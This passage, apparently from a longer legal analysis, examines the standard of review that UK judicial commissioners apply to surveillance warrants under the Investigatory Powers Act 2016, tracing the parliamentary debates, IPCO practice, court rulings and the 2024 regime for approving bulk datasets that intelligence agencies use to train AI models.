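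May's statement rules out full merits review but little else. Courts say they are not retaking a decision even when they assess its proportionality for themselves. Looking for flaws can also involve close review, as it did in control-order cases. An official who wanted deference and a commissioner who wanted to look closely could therefore both quote her.

### The case for an equal lock

Shami Chakrabarti, then director of the civil-liberties group Liberty, thought the government had misnamed its scheme. In a real double lock, she said, the judge could tell the minister, "I can substitute my decision on the merits for yours." Critics called this an equal lock, because the minister and the judge would each have to be satisfied on the whole question. Its main attraction is that it doesn't depend on where a case falls on Chamberlain's spectrum, so a judge who thought the exporters' warrant disproportionate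 would refuse it.

Peter Carter, a criminal barrister, thought the committee could solve the problem by deleting the words about judicial review, because their meaning was uncertain. In an earlier case about whether prosecutors should have charged a trafficked young woman, Lord Judge had said that the court would apply something other than conventional judicial review, and Carter said no barrister he knew in the field understood what the test was. He called "necessary" and "proportionate" perfect words if Parliament left them alone.

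Forsyth agreed that deleting the words would probably give judges more effective control, and that one might well call the result a double lock. But he thought it would be a step backwards, because the judge would duplicate the minister's work. Deletion might not have had this effect, because the clause would still have told commissioners to "review" the minister's conclusions, and judges would probably still have left ministers the margin that Pannick expected.

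Forsyth would have preferred Parliament to tell judges to defer. Another clause of the draft Bill seemed to do that, since it forbade commissioners to act contrary to the public interest or to prejudice national security. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service who sat on the committee, said his first reaction was "Crumbs, that really is going to shackle the judge". He then read on and found that the duty did not apply to decisions on whether to approve a warrant. The drafters had deliberately excluded these decisions, for which the duty would have mattered most.

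On 3 February 2016, the committee voted ten to four against a proposal by Stuart McDonald, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP, to delete the judicial-review clauses so that judges could decide each case on its merits. The minutes list Andrew Murrison, a Conservative MP, on both sides, but the totals add up only if he voted with the minority. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a compromise that would keep judicial review but have the Bill say that commissioners must take necessity and proportionality into account and consider the merits on the written evidence the minister had seen. It lost by seven votes to six, although Lord Murphy, the chairman, supported it. McDonald is listed on neither side, and the vote would have been tied if he had supported the compromise.

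The majority said it was satisfied with the wording because, as May had said, it would give commissioners flexibility. That did not really answer the witnesses, many of whom had complained that the test was too flexible for anyone to say what it was. The report also cited Lord Judge as agreeing with Hickman, but he agreed only partly, and his position was closer to RUSI's. He did say that judicial review had moved on from asking whether only an idiot could have made the decision, but he had a "lawyerly" hesitation about using the phrase at all. He also wanted judges to authorise ordinary criminal warrants, as they did for police surveillance, but thought it "simply inappropriate" for them to second-guess the Home Secretary on national security.

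The committee asked for more judicial control elsewhere. It wanted commissioners to approve major changes to interception warrants and to review urgent warrants within 24 hours. The draft allowed five working days for that review, and Parliament eventually settled on three.

### From "review" to "determine"

The argument resumed when a committee of MPs examined the Bill itself. According to Hansard's *Investigatory Powers Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2016), the official record, Anderson told them in March that the test was neither a rubber stamp nor "simply a test of rationality or process", and that judges should see all the evidence the minister had seen. He believed he had received a private assurance about the evidence.

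Sara Ogilvie of Liberty thought Parliament should write such assurances into the Bill. She accepted that commissioners would do some analysis of necessity and proportionality. But she said judges look less closely when nobody's physical liberty is at stake, and even less closely when a case also involves national security. Both would often be true of an interception warrant. Her argument was more careful than Chakrabarti's because it did not depend on treating judicial review as a check for insanity. It also matched what Chamberlain had told the Joint Committee.

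Lord Judge also gave evidence to the MPs. Keir Starmer, by then leading for the Labour opposition on the Bill, asked him about its reference to judicial review. As Starmer later told the House of Commons, Lord Judge was concerned that the reference did not make clear enough which test judges were to apply. His concern was serious because he had spent his career applying such tests and was then supervising the judges who approved police surveillance.

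Starmer tabled amendments to replace the test. They would have required commissioners to "determine" necessity and proportionality, rather than "review the Secretary of State's conclusions" on them, and would have deleted the reference to judicial review. He proposed the same changes wherever the Bill required a commissioner to approve a warrant. TheyWorkForYou's *Approval of warrants by Judicial Commissioners* (2016) records the exchange about the amendments on bulk warrants, which let agencies collect data on very large numbers of people.

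The word "determine" would have dealt with much of Forsyth's objection about duplication, because the commissioner would have determined only whether the warrant was necessary and proportionate. A minister could still have refused a proportionate warrant to intercept a foreign diplomat because it might cause a row with an ally, and the commissioner could not have approved it instead. Nor could the commissioner have refused a necessary and proportionate warrant because it was bad diplomacy. Starmer's version was therefore closer to proportionality review by an independent judge than to full merits review, even though both sides described it as letting judges take the decision.

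MPs also had a milder alternative, which kept judicial review but barred a commissioner from approving a warrant unless satisfied that there were "reasonable grounds for believing" it to be necessary and proportionate. According to an explanatory note, this would make commissioners consider the underlying facts as well as the process. The wording resembles the test of suspicion in *MB*. It would have helped with Ryder's problem, because a commissioner could have found that an informant's gossip did not provide reasonable grounds. But it would probably not have stopped the exporters' warrant, because the judge in that case accepts that a sensible person could believe the warrant proportionate.

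By the time the committee reached bulk warrants on 21 April, both sides had made their arguments several times. Starmer said that repeating his would not persuade anyone, and withdrew his amendments. The committee approved the clause by nine votes to two, but John Hayes, the security minister, left room for a compromise. He said that if the two sides made progress towards a "synthesis", it would apply across the Bill.

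### "A sufficient degree of care"

The government tabled a compromise amendment on the morning of the debate, 6 June 2016. It kept the judicial-review limb of the test and added what is now the privacy limb, which requires considering necessity and proportionality carefully enough to comply with the privacy duties.

Starmer welcomed this as a third option between retaking the decision and carrying out an ordinary review. According to Hansard's *Investigatory Powers Bill Debate* (2016), he argued that it confined commissioners to the strict end of judicial review, because the privacy duty would require them to consider personally whether less intrusive means could achieve the same aim. That would be a much stricter test than asking whether any reasonable minister could have issued the warrant.

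In the exporters' case, the commissioner would therefore have to consider whether starting with secondary data would work. But the amendment doesn't say what to do if the commissioner concludes that it probably would but accepts that the minister's contrary view is reasonable. Starmer's speech did not deal with that situation. He had shown that commissioners must ask the question themselves, but not that their answer prevails over the minister's.

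Hayes said the government was responding to a fear that different commissioners would interpret judicial review differently, and called the amendment "a tighter definition of their role". Robert Buckland, the Solicitor General, suggested that the test would now depend on the facts of a case, not the personality of the commissioner. This went further than Chamberlain had expected any government to go. Starmer had told the House that the amendment meant close scrutiny, and Hayes had agreed that it addressed Starmer's point. But neither minister said in his own words that commissioners must always review warrants intensively, the statement Chamberlain had proposed asking for.

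Joanna Cherry, the SNP's lead on the Bill and also a lawyer, raised a more practical difficulty. Judicial review examines the reasons for a decision, but the minister had no duty to give any. "How can there be judicial review when no reasons are given?" she asked. Without reasons, a commissioner cannot tell whether the minister rejected secondary data after careful thought, forgot about it, or was influenced by something irrelevant, such as a newspaper headline.

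Starmer conceded that having the minister's reasons would make the task easier but thought that commissioners could manage without them. They would receive the decision and the material behind it, and could ask for further help. Hayes confirmed that they would see the same information as the minister. A commissioner could then judge whether the material supports a warrant, but could not see how the minister weighed it. The case for deferring to a minister's judgment is weak if nobody can see that the minister exercised any. Carter had argued to the Joint Committee that, with no reasons to review, a commissioner ought to consider the warrant from scratch.

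Requiring written reasons for every warrant would have placed a real burden on the Home Secretary. Victoria Atkins, a Conservative member of the Joint Committee and a former barrister, had worked out that the Home Secretary dealt with about nine interception warrants a day on top of other work. She also suspected that written reasons would create a "lawyer's paradise". A sensible compromise might have been to require a couple of sentences on why a less intrusive method would not do. A minister could have written them in a few minutes, and the commissioner would have learned about the part of the decision that is hardest to reconstruct from the file.

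Davis said that the law should not change depending on the judge. He also said that the Home Secretary, with roughly ten warrants a day, could not give each one enough attention, since even an hour would be too little. This was why he and others had wanted a judgment based on reasons. Starmer replied that the test was now "crystal clear" and that commissioners would not have a minister's other duties, although some cases would still be urgent.

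The answer about time is the stronger of the two. Several commissioners can share the warrants, and a judge who spends the morning on one difficult file may notice something that a minister missed between meetings. But that answer also undermines the argument for deference, since it is odd to give heavy weight to a view that a busy minister formed in a few minutes. Starmer claimed too much about certainty. Two commissioners could read the exporters' file with equal care, agree that secondary data would probably be enough, and still disagree about whether the minister's contrary view was good enough for approval.

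### The Lords and the final text

Some peers still wanted commissioners to take their own decisions, and in July 2016 they proposed amendments to that effect, along with one that would have made commissioners consider the minister's reasons. Lord Keen, replying for the government, said his own front door had a double lock: "The two locks work differently but they are equally effective." According to Hansard's *Investigatory Powers Bill Debate* (2016), he also reminded peers that none of the three reviews behind the Bill had recommended fully judicial authorisation for all warrants.

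This was true, but Anderson and RUSI had both wanted judges to authorise ordinary crime warrants. The comparison with the front door also assumes what Keen needed to show, that the commissioner would stop a warrant the minister had approved by mistake. A commissioner who accepts any reasonable decision by the minister will stop one that is absurd or based on a misunderstanding of the law, but will let through one that is merely wrong. Merely wrong decisions are probably much more common.

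Keen said the amendment about reasons rested on a misunderstanding. The application already sets out why the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and the minister only has to confirm that he or she personally agrees. Keen said the commissioner will refuse approval if the evidence in the application does not sufficiently support the decision.

That last remark is more useful to a strict commissioner than anything else Keen said. It suggests that commissioners should judge the strength of the evidence for themselves rather than accept the minister's view of the facts, as Ryder had feared they would. In the exporters' case, a commissioner could ask what evidence the department has that secondary data would fail, and refuse if the application contained only an assertion. But Keen also said the "care" amendment put the matter beyond doubt "if it needed to be", as though it had changed very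 little, whereas Starmer had supported the same words because he thought they changed a great deal.

Lord Lester, a Liberal Democrat barrister, thought the principles of judicial review were flexible enough to prevent abuse, and told peers that judges took care not to decide the merits of matters that belonged to ministers. Lord Murphy, who had signed interception warrants alone as a minister, said the judge's precise role still needed to be made clear, even after the government's changes in the Commons. A New Zealand judge had told his committee about a system in which minister and judge seemed to look at a warrant "with the same eyes". Murphy asked whether a British commissioner would do so too or would look at it simply as a judge.

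The Act kept both the reference to judicial review and the words about care. The main versions of the test would have led to different outcomes for the exporters' warrant, which the judge considers reasonable but would narrowly refuse.

| Version | What the commissioner must do | Result for the exporters' warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Bill, November 2015 | Review the minister's conclusions on judicial-review principles | Probably approved, unless the commissioner chooses close review |
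| Starmer's amendments, April 2016 | Determine whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate | Refused |
| Alternative amendments, April 2016 | Apply judicial-review principles and be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds for believing the warrant necessary and proportionate | Probably approved |
| Government amendment, June 2016, and the Act | Apply judicial-review principles and consider necessity and proportionality with sufficient care to comply with the privacy duties | Unclear |

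The draft Bill required the commissioner only to review the minister's conclusions. On their face, the words added in the Act require the commissioner to consider necessity and proportionality directly as well. A commissioner would now break the law by checking only whether the minister had followed the right steps, or by never considering less intrusive means. The added words also make it much harder to argue that Parliament wanted a bare *Wednesbury* test, which even a hurried reading of the file might satisfy.

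But Parliament kept the word "review". It rejected or dropped every version that would have told commissioners to decide whether a warrant was necessary and proportionate, or even to be satisfied that there were reasonable grounds for believing it was. A lawyer for the government could reasonably argue from this history that commissioners must think hard about a warrant and then respect a defensible decision by the minister. An opposing lawyer could answer that courts applying judicial-review principles decide proportionality for themselves when human rights are at stake, so Parliament did not need to write "determine" into the Act.

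The second argument seems better, because it fits both *Miss Behavin'* and what Starmer told the Commons, which ministers did not contradict. But it does not settle how much weight a commissioner should give the minister's opinion during the review. Parliament left this to the commissioners, who published their own reading in their 2018 advisory notice.

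## How the judicial commissioners apply the test, and what courts have said of it

Advisory Notice 1/2018 (IPCO, 2018) sets out how the commissioners apply the test. It was published in March 2018, three months before the double lock began to apply to the intelligence agencies, and was meant for the general public as well as for the bodies that apply for warrants. The first Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, a serving appeal judge, held the post at the time.

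### The advisory notice

The commissioners rejected *Wednesbury* as their test. According to Computer Weekly's *Regulator takes tougher line than expected on surveillance warrants*, they would assess whether a warrant was necessary, proportionate and lawful, and would not approve it simply because the minister's decision fell within the bounds of reasonableness. David Anderson, who had wanted judges to issue the warrants themselves, said IPCO had "planted a flag on the government's lawn". The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg, who had once suggested to Home Office officials that a test of irrationality was not much of a safeguard, thought the commissioners would have lost the public's confidence if they had used one.

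Some of the questions commissioners ask come from the Act's privacy duties. They must consider whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same thing, and whether the information needs more protection because it is sensitive. They must also consider the security of telecommunications and postal systems, and any other public interest in privacy. The remaining questions are the four proportionality questions from *Shvidler*. In the exporters' case, the commissioner must therefore consider secondary data twice, once under the privacy duties and once under the third proportionality question.

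Commissioners are much more deferential about the aims of surveillance. They regard foreign policy and national security as matters for politicians, and the notice gives ministers "a very wide margin of judgment" on them. That margin is easy to apply when the question is whether Britain should enforce sanctions against a particular country, but harder when the department says that a few weeks spent on secondary data might let a shipment through, and that only a minister can judge how much that matters to national security.

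Computer Weekly describes the margin as covering whether a warrant is a legitimate way to pursue such aims, which could include part of the choice of method. But if it covered the whole choice, commissioners would have little reason to ask whether a less intrusive method would work. The more sensible reading is probably that ministers get the margin on how important the aim is, and commissioners decide for themselves whether the agency needs to read everybody's messages to achieve it.

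The notice also sets out what applicants must disclose against their own case to both the minister and the commissioner. This includes the effect on bystanders, credible evidence that the target is not a proper subject of interest, and whether the information could be obtained less intrusively. If the agency had caught a similar gang the year before using only call records, it would have to mention this in its application about the exporters. Applicants must also point out where the law is unclear, or where they rely on a new or contentious interpretation of it.

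Most applications are routine requests or renewals, and commissioners deal with them quickly and on less detailed information. They examine new or controversial techniques more closely, and can consult technical specialists, a panel of outside experts and a barrister known as standing counsel about them. Tom Hickman, the standing counsel when the commissioners began work, had predicted this reading of the test in 2015.

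Anderson thought commissioners might sometimes hear standing counsel and the agency argue about a warrant, which would be a step towards the contested hearings that the United States and Canada hold for certain warrants. He thought this would be especially useful for warrants affecting many people, such as every mobile phone user in a town. It would still fall short of the special advocates that Lord Pannick wanted, because standing counsel advises the commissioner and does not represent the target.

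The notice is not binding. IPCO (2018) called it a guide that the commissioners had agreed after extensive discussions, and expected to amend it as they gained experience. IPCO could hardly have made it binding, since each commissioner makes a judicial decision under a test that Parliament set. But because each commissioner may depart from the guide, it cannot guarantee the consistency that ministers wanted from the 2016 amendment.

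### When the papers go back to the minister

Commissioners who can consult a technology panel may know more about a technique than the minister did. Rozenberg asked Fulford what would happen if a commissioner came across something that might have changed the minister's mind. Fulford said that commissioners could not use extra information of their own and end up "approving a warrant that the minister would have refused". He would return the papers to the minister to reconsider, even if the new information strengthened the case for the warrant.

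Suppose the panel tells the commissioner about new software that can often pick out a smuggling ring from call records. The commissioner doubts it would work on the exporters and still thinks the wider warrant is proportionate. But the minister has never heard of the software and might have wanted to try it first. If the commissioner approved the warrant, the agency would read the whole company's messages on the authority of a minister who might have said no if told about the software.

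The same thing can happen with information that supports the warrant. For example, an application might not explain why secondary data would fail, and the agency, when asked, might say that the suspects all share an office phone, so call records can't show which of them made a call. This may be an excellent reason for the warrant, but it wasn't the minister's. A commissioner who relied on it would be making the case for the warrant as well as checking it.

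Fulford explained that his rule exists because commissioners review ministers' decisions and do not take those decisions themselves. A commissioner can scrutinise the minister's conclusion as closely as he or she likes and still be reviewing it, but the minister must first have reached that conclusion on the same information. Someone carrying out merits review would not need the rule, because they take the decision themselves and can use the best information available.

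In one respect this makes commissioners stricter than the courts. *MB* and *Miss Behavin'* showed that a court can uphold a decision on facts or reasoning the decision-maker never considered, whereas Fulford would have sent the papers back. His approach adds some delay, but the Act has a separate procedure for urgent warrants. It also means that a minister whose warrant later causes a scandal cannot claim that the commissioner approved it on facts the minister never saw.

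The rule doesn't help with the original exporters' case, where the minister and the judge read the same file and disagree. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2018* (2020) came closer to addressing this in a passage about thematic warrants, which can cover a group such as a gang whose members the agency cannot yet name. IPCO wrote that where a warrant would cover a larger number of people, commissioners "need to be satisfied" that less intrusive means could not achieve the objective.

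This is stricter than the Act, which only requires commissioners to have regard to less intrusive means. A commissioner who applied it literally to the exporters would refuse the warrant, because the judge in that case thinks secondary data would probably be enough. An annual report cannot change the law, but the passage suggests that commissioners expect to be persuaded themselves on this question, and would not approve a warrant just because the minister's answer was sensible.

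Commissioners also check that a thematic warrant has clear boundaries, which matters because they have less control after approving it. If the agency identifies another member of the gang, a senior official in the minister's department can add that person to the warrant. The department then notifies a commissioner, although the Joint Committee had asked for more than this.

### Why commissioners rarely refuse

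In his report on 2018, Fulford wrote that the commissioners had refused only a few of the applications they considered. The double lock did not cover most of the agencies' warrants until the end of June that year, or interception by the police until late September. But IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) also recorded few refusals, which it described as consistent with previous years.

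There were just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) reports more than 300,000 applications and warrants for 2024. Both totals include requests for communications data that IPCO's staff can authorise without a judge, so comparing the refusals with them would be misleading. When the commissioners started work, IPCO expected them to receive about 3,000 applications a year for interception warrants and another 4,000 for bugging and similar powers.

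Fulford insisted that the small number of refusals did not mean weak scrutiny. By the time an application reaches a commissioner, several people in the agency and the department have examined it, often with legal advice, and a minister or senior officer has approved it. If the agency wants to do something new or contentious, it often briefs the commissioners first, and they may give a general view of what would be lawful. Fulford also encouraged commissioners to ask for more information before refusing an application that only needed a better explanation. He thought applications that had gone through this process were naturally likely to succeed.

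This is plausible, but a system that worked badly could produce the same figures. Two departments might each send the commissioners 1,000 applications. In the first, the lawyers have already removed almost all the bad applications, and the commissioners refuse the three that remain. In the second, 100 applications are bad, but the commissioners read too quickly and refuse only three of them. Both departments have a refusal rate of 0.3%.

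The early briefings make the figures even harder to interpret. If a commissioner says at a briefing that a new technique looks disproportionate, the agency may drop the idea, which prevents many warrants without any refusals. But a commissioner who encouraged the idea at the briefing might find it awkward to refuse the application later. IPCO tries to limit this risk by keeping early views general and non-binding. It also controls and documents exchanges about individual applications to keep the commissioners at arm's length from the agency.

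The commissioners' limited time is another reason for caution. Fulford expected about four to be on duty at once. If they shared 7,000 applications over 250 working days, each would decide about seven a day. MPs thought the Home Secretary was handling nine or ten interception warrants a day in 2016, which is not much more, although the Home Secretary also had a department to run. IPCO has since reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work to save money, while warrant applications stayed fairly steady between 2022 and 2024.

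To judge how careful the commissioners are, it would be more useful to know how often they ask questions about an application before deciding, and how often the agency then narrows the warrant or withdraws it. IPCO's 2018 report says only that commissioners "occasionally" ask for additional information before deciding. Since IPCO documents these exchanges, it could presumably publish a count without revealing anything about the operations.

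IPCO could also have two commissioners review the same file independently, to see how often they disagreed. It could slip in a few invented applications with serious flaws, as airports test security staff with fake bombs. Its inspectors could take a sample of approved warrants and ask whether a less intrusive method would have produced the same intelligence. They are well placed to do this because they already visit the agencies after the event and share their findings with the commissioners. If they regularly found that call records would have been enough, the low refusal rate would be much more concerning.

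Such checks would depend on IPCO having access to the files. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, by then Sir Brian Leveson, certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. Leveson challenged the decision and obtained the documents in September 2024.

IPCO has described in some detail how, in November 2018, a commissioner refused two warrants that the Foreign Secretary had approved for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. MI6 wanted to keep and examine a class of bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information mostly about people of no intelligence interest. The commissioner was not persuaded that a warrant for a whole class was appropriate, or that the head of MI6 had given the application enough thought.

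It was the only refusal that anyone appealed that year. MI6 and the Foreign Office argued, among other things, that the refusal was inconsistent with other commissioners' decisions. Fulford overturned it. He disagreed with the commissioner about how far the head of MI6 had to certify matters personally. He was also satisfied that the Foreign Secretary had enough information "to justify a conclusion" that the datasets did not contain protected data, which would have ruled out a class warrant.

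Fulford asked whether the minister's conclusion had enough support, which is how a reviewer approaches a question of fact. We can learn little about proportionality from the case, because the dispute was about which kind of warrant the Act allowed. But it does show that a commissioner was willing to refuse the Foreign Secretary within five months of the double lock's introduction. If MI6 and the Foreign Office were right about the inconsistency, the result could depend on which commissioner read the file, as ministers had feared in 2016.

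### Liberty's challenge and the European Court

Liberty, which had doubted in 2016 that judicial review would be strict enough, later challenged the Act in the High Court, arguing that its powers to collect data in bulk lacked adequate safeguards and breached the rights to private life and free expression. In *Liberty v SSHD & SSFCA* (Singh and Holgate, 2019), the two judges recorded that both sides agreed that judicial-review principles include the Human Rights Act, so a commissioner must consider "for himself or herself" whether an interference with privacy is proportionate.

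The government's barrister, Sir James Eadie, added that commissioners should still give appropriate weight to the agencies' experience and opinion. Liberty accepted that this was normal in human-rights cases, and the judges gave the usual reasons for it, which are expertise and accountability.

One of Liberty's barristers was Martin Chamberlain, who had doubted in 2015 that the government would commit itself to intensive review. The government had now partly done so in court. Its lawyers could no longer easily argue that a commissioner need only check whether the minister's view of proportionality is reasonable, but they could still argue about how much weight that view deserves.

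The parties agreed on the point, so the judges did not have to hear argument on both sides and decide it. In theory a future government could try to reopen it, but that would be awkward because Singh and Holgate relied heavily on the commissioners in finding the Act compatible with human rights. They called the double lock one of the key features of the new system and thought Liberty had played down the importance of the commissioner's office.

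Chamberlain tested this with the extreme example of a warrant that let the agencies hack every computer in Birmingham and download people's private diaries. He argued that nobody would accept a law that made everyone in the city hand over their paper diaries, so the Act should not allow the electronic equivalent. The judges replied that the Act's safeguards had to be considered together. These include the double lock, later inspection by IPCO, and a tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance.

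So the protection against such a warrant is that a minister should not sign it and a commissioner should not approve it. Almost any standard of review would stop the Birmingham warrant, since no reasonable minister would want everyone's diaries. The standard would matter more if the agency had a fairly good reason to hack every computer in one office building. Similarly, the judges left the minister and the commissioner to decide whether an agency that asks for a bulk warrant should use a targeted one instead. If commissioners deferred to ministers on such questions, the safeguard the court relied on would be much weaker than it looked.

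During the case the government also disclosed problems with how MI5, the domestic security service, had handled data. Liberty argued that MI5 had acted unlawfully for several years, and that this showed the safeguards did not work in practice. The judges still upheld the Act. But a commissioner reading a warrant application has to trust much of what the agency says about how it will handle the material afterwards, and a stricter standard of review does not change that.

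In 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the bulk interception system that Britain had used before the 2016 Act. It found a breach of the right to private life, partly because ministers had authorised the interception without approval from anyone independent of the government. The court held that such approval was necessary, but that it need not come from a judge. The double lock in the 2016 Act already required independent approval for bulk warrants.

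In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights also briefly describes the 2016 Act and says, in nearly the same words as Singh and Holgate, that commissioners must consider proportionality for themselves. Supporters of the double lock should be careful with this passage, because it comes from the part of the judgment that describes British law. The court was not deciding whether the new test was good enough or whether commissioners applied it that way in practice.

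Liberty went back to the British courts and had some success. In 2022, Computer Weekly's *Spy agencies need 'independent authorisation' to access telecoms data, say judges* reported on a High Court ruling about the agencies' access to communications data. IPCO now says its newer duties include authorising in advance the agencies' targeted requests for such data when the only purpose is to deal with serious crime.

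The following year Liberty argued on appeal that the 2016 Act did not meet the requirements of *Big Brother Watch*. The Court of Appeal (2023) examined the rules for each type of warrant and found the safeguards adequate with one exception. When the agencies shared material from bulk personal datasets with other countries, the rules protecting it did not appear in any law, code or public document. The judges also sent a question about journalists' sources and bulk hacking back to the High Court. The barrister Emma Price writes in *The Data Brief* that the judges found the Act provides adequately for independent authorisation before officials can access data.

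After this litigation, a commissioner who receives the exporters' file has to decide whether the warrant is proportionate, giving some weight to the agency's and the minister's views. The commissioner cannot approve it just because the minister's view of secondary data is defensible. If the commissioner still believes, after weighing those views, that secondary data would be enough, the right decision is to refuse.

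But the judge in that case would only narrowly refuse, and giving the minister's view a little more weight could change the result. Singh and Holgate did not say how much weight to give it. A commissioner who accepted the agency's estimate of the delay but gave little weight to its view of the fair balance would be following the agreed approach and would probably still refuse.

### Orders to technology companies

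A minister can also order a communications company to maintain the ability to help with interception or hacking, so that it can act quickly when a warrant arrives. Under section 254 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a commissioner must approve the minister's decision to give such an order, called a technical capability notice. IPCO reported that commissioners approved all the notices they considered in 2018 and gave written reasons. Those notices continued arrangements that existed under older laws, so it is not surprising that none were rejected.

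A later notice was far more controversial. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted files customers store on its cloud service. Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain that month. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order, limited to British users' data.

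Unlike the exporters' warrant, an order like this can harm people whose files the British authorities never open. If a company builds a way into its customers' encrypted files, criminals or foreign spies may find it too. The privacy duties cover this risk, because they require commissioners to consider the security of telecommunications systems. A commissioner might accept the minister's view of how useful the files would be to the police and MI5. But the minister's responsibility for national security is a poor reason to defer on how likely criminals or spies are to find the way in, which is a technical question the commissioner can put to IPCO's own panel of experts.

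Unlike the target of an interception warrant, the company also knows about the order and can object to it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary overview describes the procedure for a related order, which makes a company keep records of its customers' communications. The company can ask the minister to review the order, and the minister must consult a technical board and a commissioner. The minister can then confirm or change the order only if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner approves. At that stage the approver can consider the company's arguments, so depends less on the department to point out the weaknesses in its own case.

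## Approving datasets and AI models for British intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies need data to build AI models, and much of it concerns people they have no interest in. In the exporters' case, an agency might want a model that flags employees who seem to be discussing illegal shipments in the company's intercepted messages. To train the model on how people in the trade write, the agency could use an archive of business news and several million posts copied from a public web forum for shipping workers. Each collection is a bulk personal dataset. Until October 2024, the agency needed a double-lock warrant to keep and examine either one, even though anyone could read the news archive.

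The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people could have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. This procedure, known as the low/no regime, is set out in Part 7A of the 2016 Act. A judicial commissioner still takes part but decides a much narrower question than in a warrant case.

### Why the agencies wanted a lighter procedure

The government had asked Lord (David) Anderson to review its plans. His *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) describes how the agencies already used bulk datasets for AI. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had built a model that searches for key words in English and a foreign language at once, so analysts could sort documents in languages they didn't know. MI5 told him that datasets could help it train models to detect firearms in pictures. Anderson explained that agencies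 doing this work are interested in the structure of the whole dataset, not in looking up individuals.

The need for warrants slowed the agencies' AI development. Between 2018 and 2023, MI5 typically took more than three months from identifying a dataset to obtaining judicial approval of a new warrant. AI developers often need to try several training sets to find one that works. The agencies' commercial partners could use the same data freely. Anderson heard that data scientists were baffled that they had to wait months for a warrant to use standard open-source training data.

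But the agencies told him that the double lock itself was "reasonably efficient". Their larger complaints were about having to search each dataset for sensitive material beforehand, and about the rules on storing the dataset and recording every use of it. So the delays were a good reason to relax those requirements, but a weaker reason to reduce what the judge decides.

The agencies originally wanted to authorise for themselves the datasets in which people have low or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Anderson agreed to the lighter regime only if a commissioner approved the classification first, because an agency will always have an interest in calling a dataset harmless. He thought this was a narrow task, well within a senior judge's expertise. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of their datasets would qualify, and GCHQ estimated about 8%.

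### What the commissioner reviews

Under Part 7A, the head of an agency, or an official acting for the head, grants an "individual authorisation" to keep and examine a dataset. That person must believe that the dataset meets the low/no test, that the authorisation is necessary for the agency's functions, and that the conduct is proportionate. The agency must also have storage arrangements that a minister has approved. A commissioner must then approve the decision, unless the case is urgent or the dataset belongs to an approved category.

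The low/no test depends on all the circumstances, including:

- the nature of the data
- how far the people concerned made it public or agreed to its publication
- whether an editor or other professional controlled its publication
- how widely known it is
- how far others have already used it in public.

The news archive passes easily. The forum is a harder case, because its members chose to post in public but used nicknames, had no editor, and may have written about an illness or a violent boss. Anderson concluded that meeting any one criterion should not be enough, using the example of hacked personal data posted on a little-known part of the dark web. Such data is technically public, but its owners never agreed to its release and few people know it is there.

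Under section 226BB of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the commissioner must review the agency's conclusion on whether the dataset meets this test. The section repeats the judicial-review and privacy limbs of the standard for interception warrants in almost the same words. For interception, the commissioner applies that standard to necessity and proportionality, but here the agency decides those for itself and the commissioner reviews only the classification.

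A commissioner who agreed that there was low or no reasonable expectation of privacy in the forum posts, but thought the model a waste of time, would therefore have no clear ground for refusing. The privacy duties complicate this a little because they include having regard to less intrusive means. A commissioner might argue that complying with them requires asking whether invented posts would train the model just as well. That argument would probably fail, because section 226BB requires care only over the classification, and Anderson had recommended a check of exactly that scope.

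Commissioners have good reason to review the classification itself strictly, because the usual grounds for deference are weak. The agency knows what is in the dataset but has no special insight into how much privacy forum members can expect for their posts, and the official who grants the authorisation is not a minister. Anderson also accepted that a reasonable expectation of privacy is broadly the test for whether the right to private life applies, and since *Miss Behavin'*, courts have decided human-rights questions for themselves. The same judicial-review wording may therefore justify closer review here than it does for a warrant, though of a much smaller part of the decision.

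### Approving a whole category

An agency can also ask a commissioner to approve a category of datasets. A category authorisation does not itself allow the agency to keep any datasets, according to the explanatory notes to the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*. An official must still authorise each dataset individually, but does not need a commissioner's approval if the dataset falls within the category. According to the government's code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), an agency may get a category approved before it has any datasets to put in it.

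| Procedure | Who makes the first decision | What the commissioner reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warrant for a bulk dataset | Minister | Necessity and proportionality |
| Individual authorisation, no approved category | Agency head or official | Whether the dataset meets the low/no test |
| Individual authorisation within an approved category | Agency head or official | Nothing about that dataset. The commissioner has already reviewed whether any dataset in the category would meet the test |

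Suppose a judicial commissioner approves the category "publicly available text for training language models" in January. If an official decides in March that posts from a shipping forum belong in it, the agency can start using them without a commissioner having considered them. The official may ask for a commissioner's approval but doesn't have to.

Anderson had proposed a stricter system, in which a minister would authorise each class of datasets, subject to a commissioner's approval, so that a politician was responsible for it. The agency would also have had to notify a commissioner whenever it added a dataset. Part 7A gives the minister's role to the agency and does not require this notification.

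A careful commissioner still has considerable power when the category first comes up for approval, because every dataset within it must pass the test. Publicly available text, for example, includes a public forum for recovering addicts. That should be enough reason to refuse the category until the agency narrows it, for instance to text that professional editors have published. The category lasts twelve months, and a commissioner must approve its renewal. But Anderson learned that neither ministers nor commissioners had ever refused to renew a bulk dataset warrant, so renewals should not be relied on to catch a badly drawn category.

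Shortly before the regime began, the agencies showed IPCO some draft applications, and IPCO raised concerns about how the agencies had defined the categories. It also discussed at length whether the intended use of a dataset affects people's expectation of privacy. The Home Office's draft code said that it might, and gave building and testing machine-learning models as an example.

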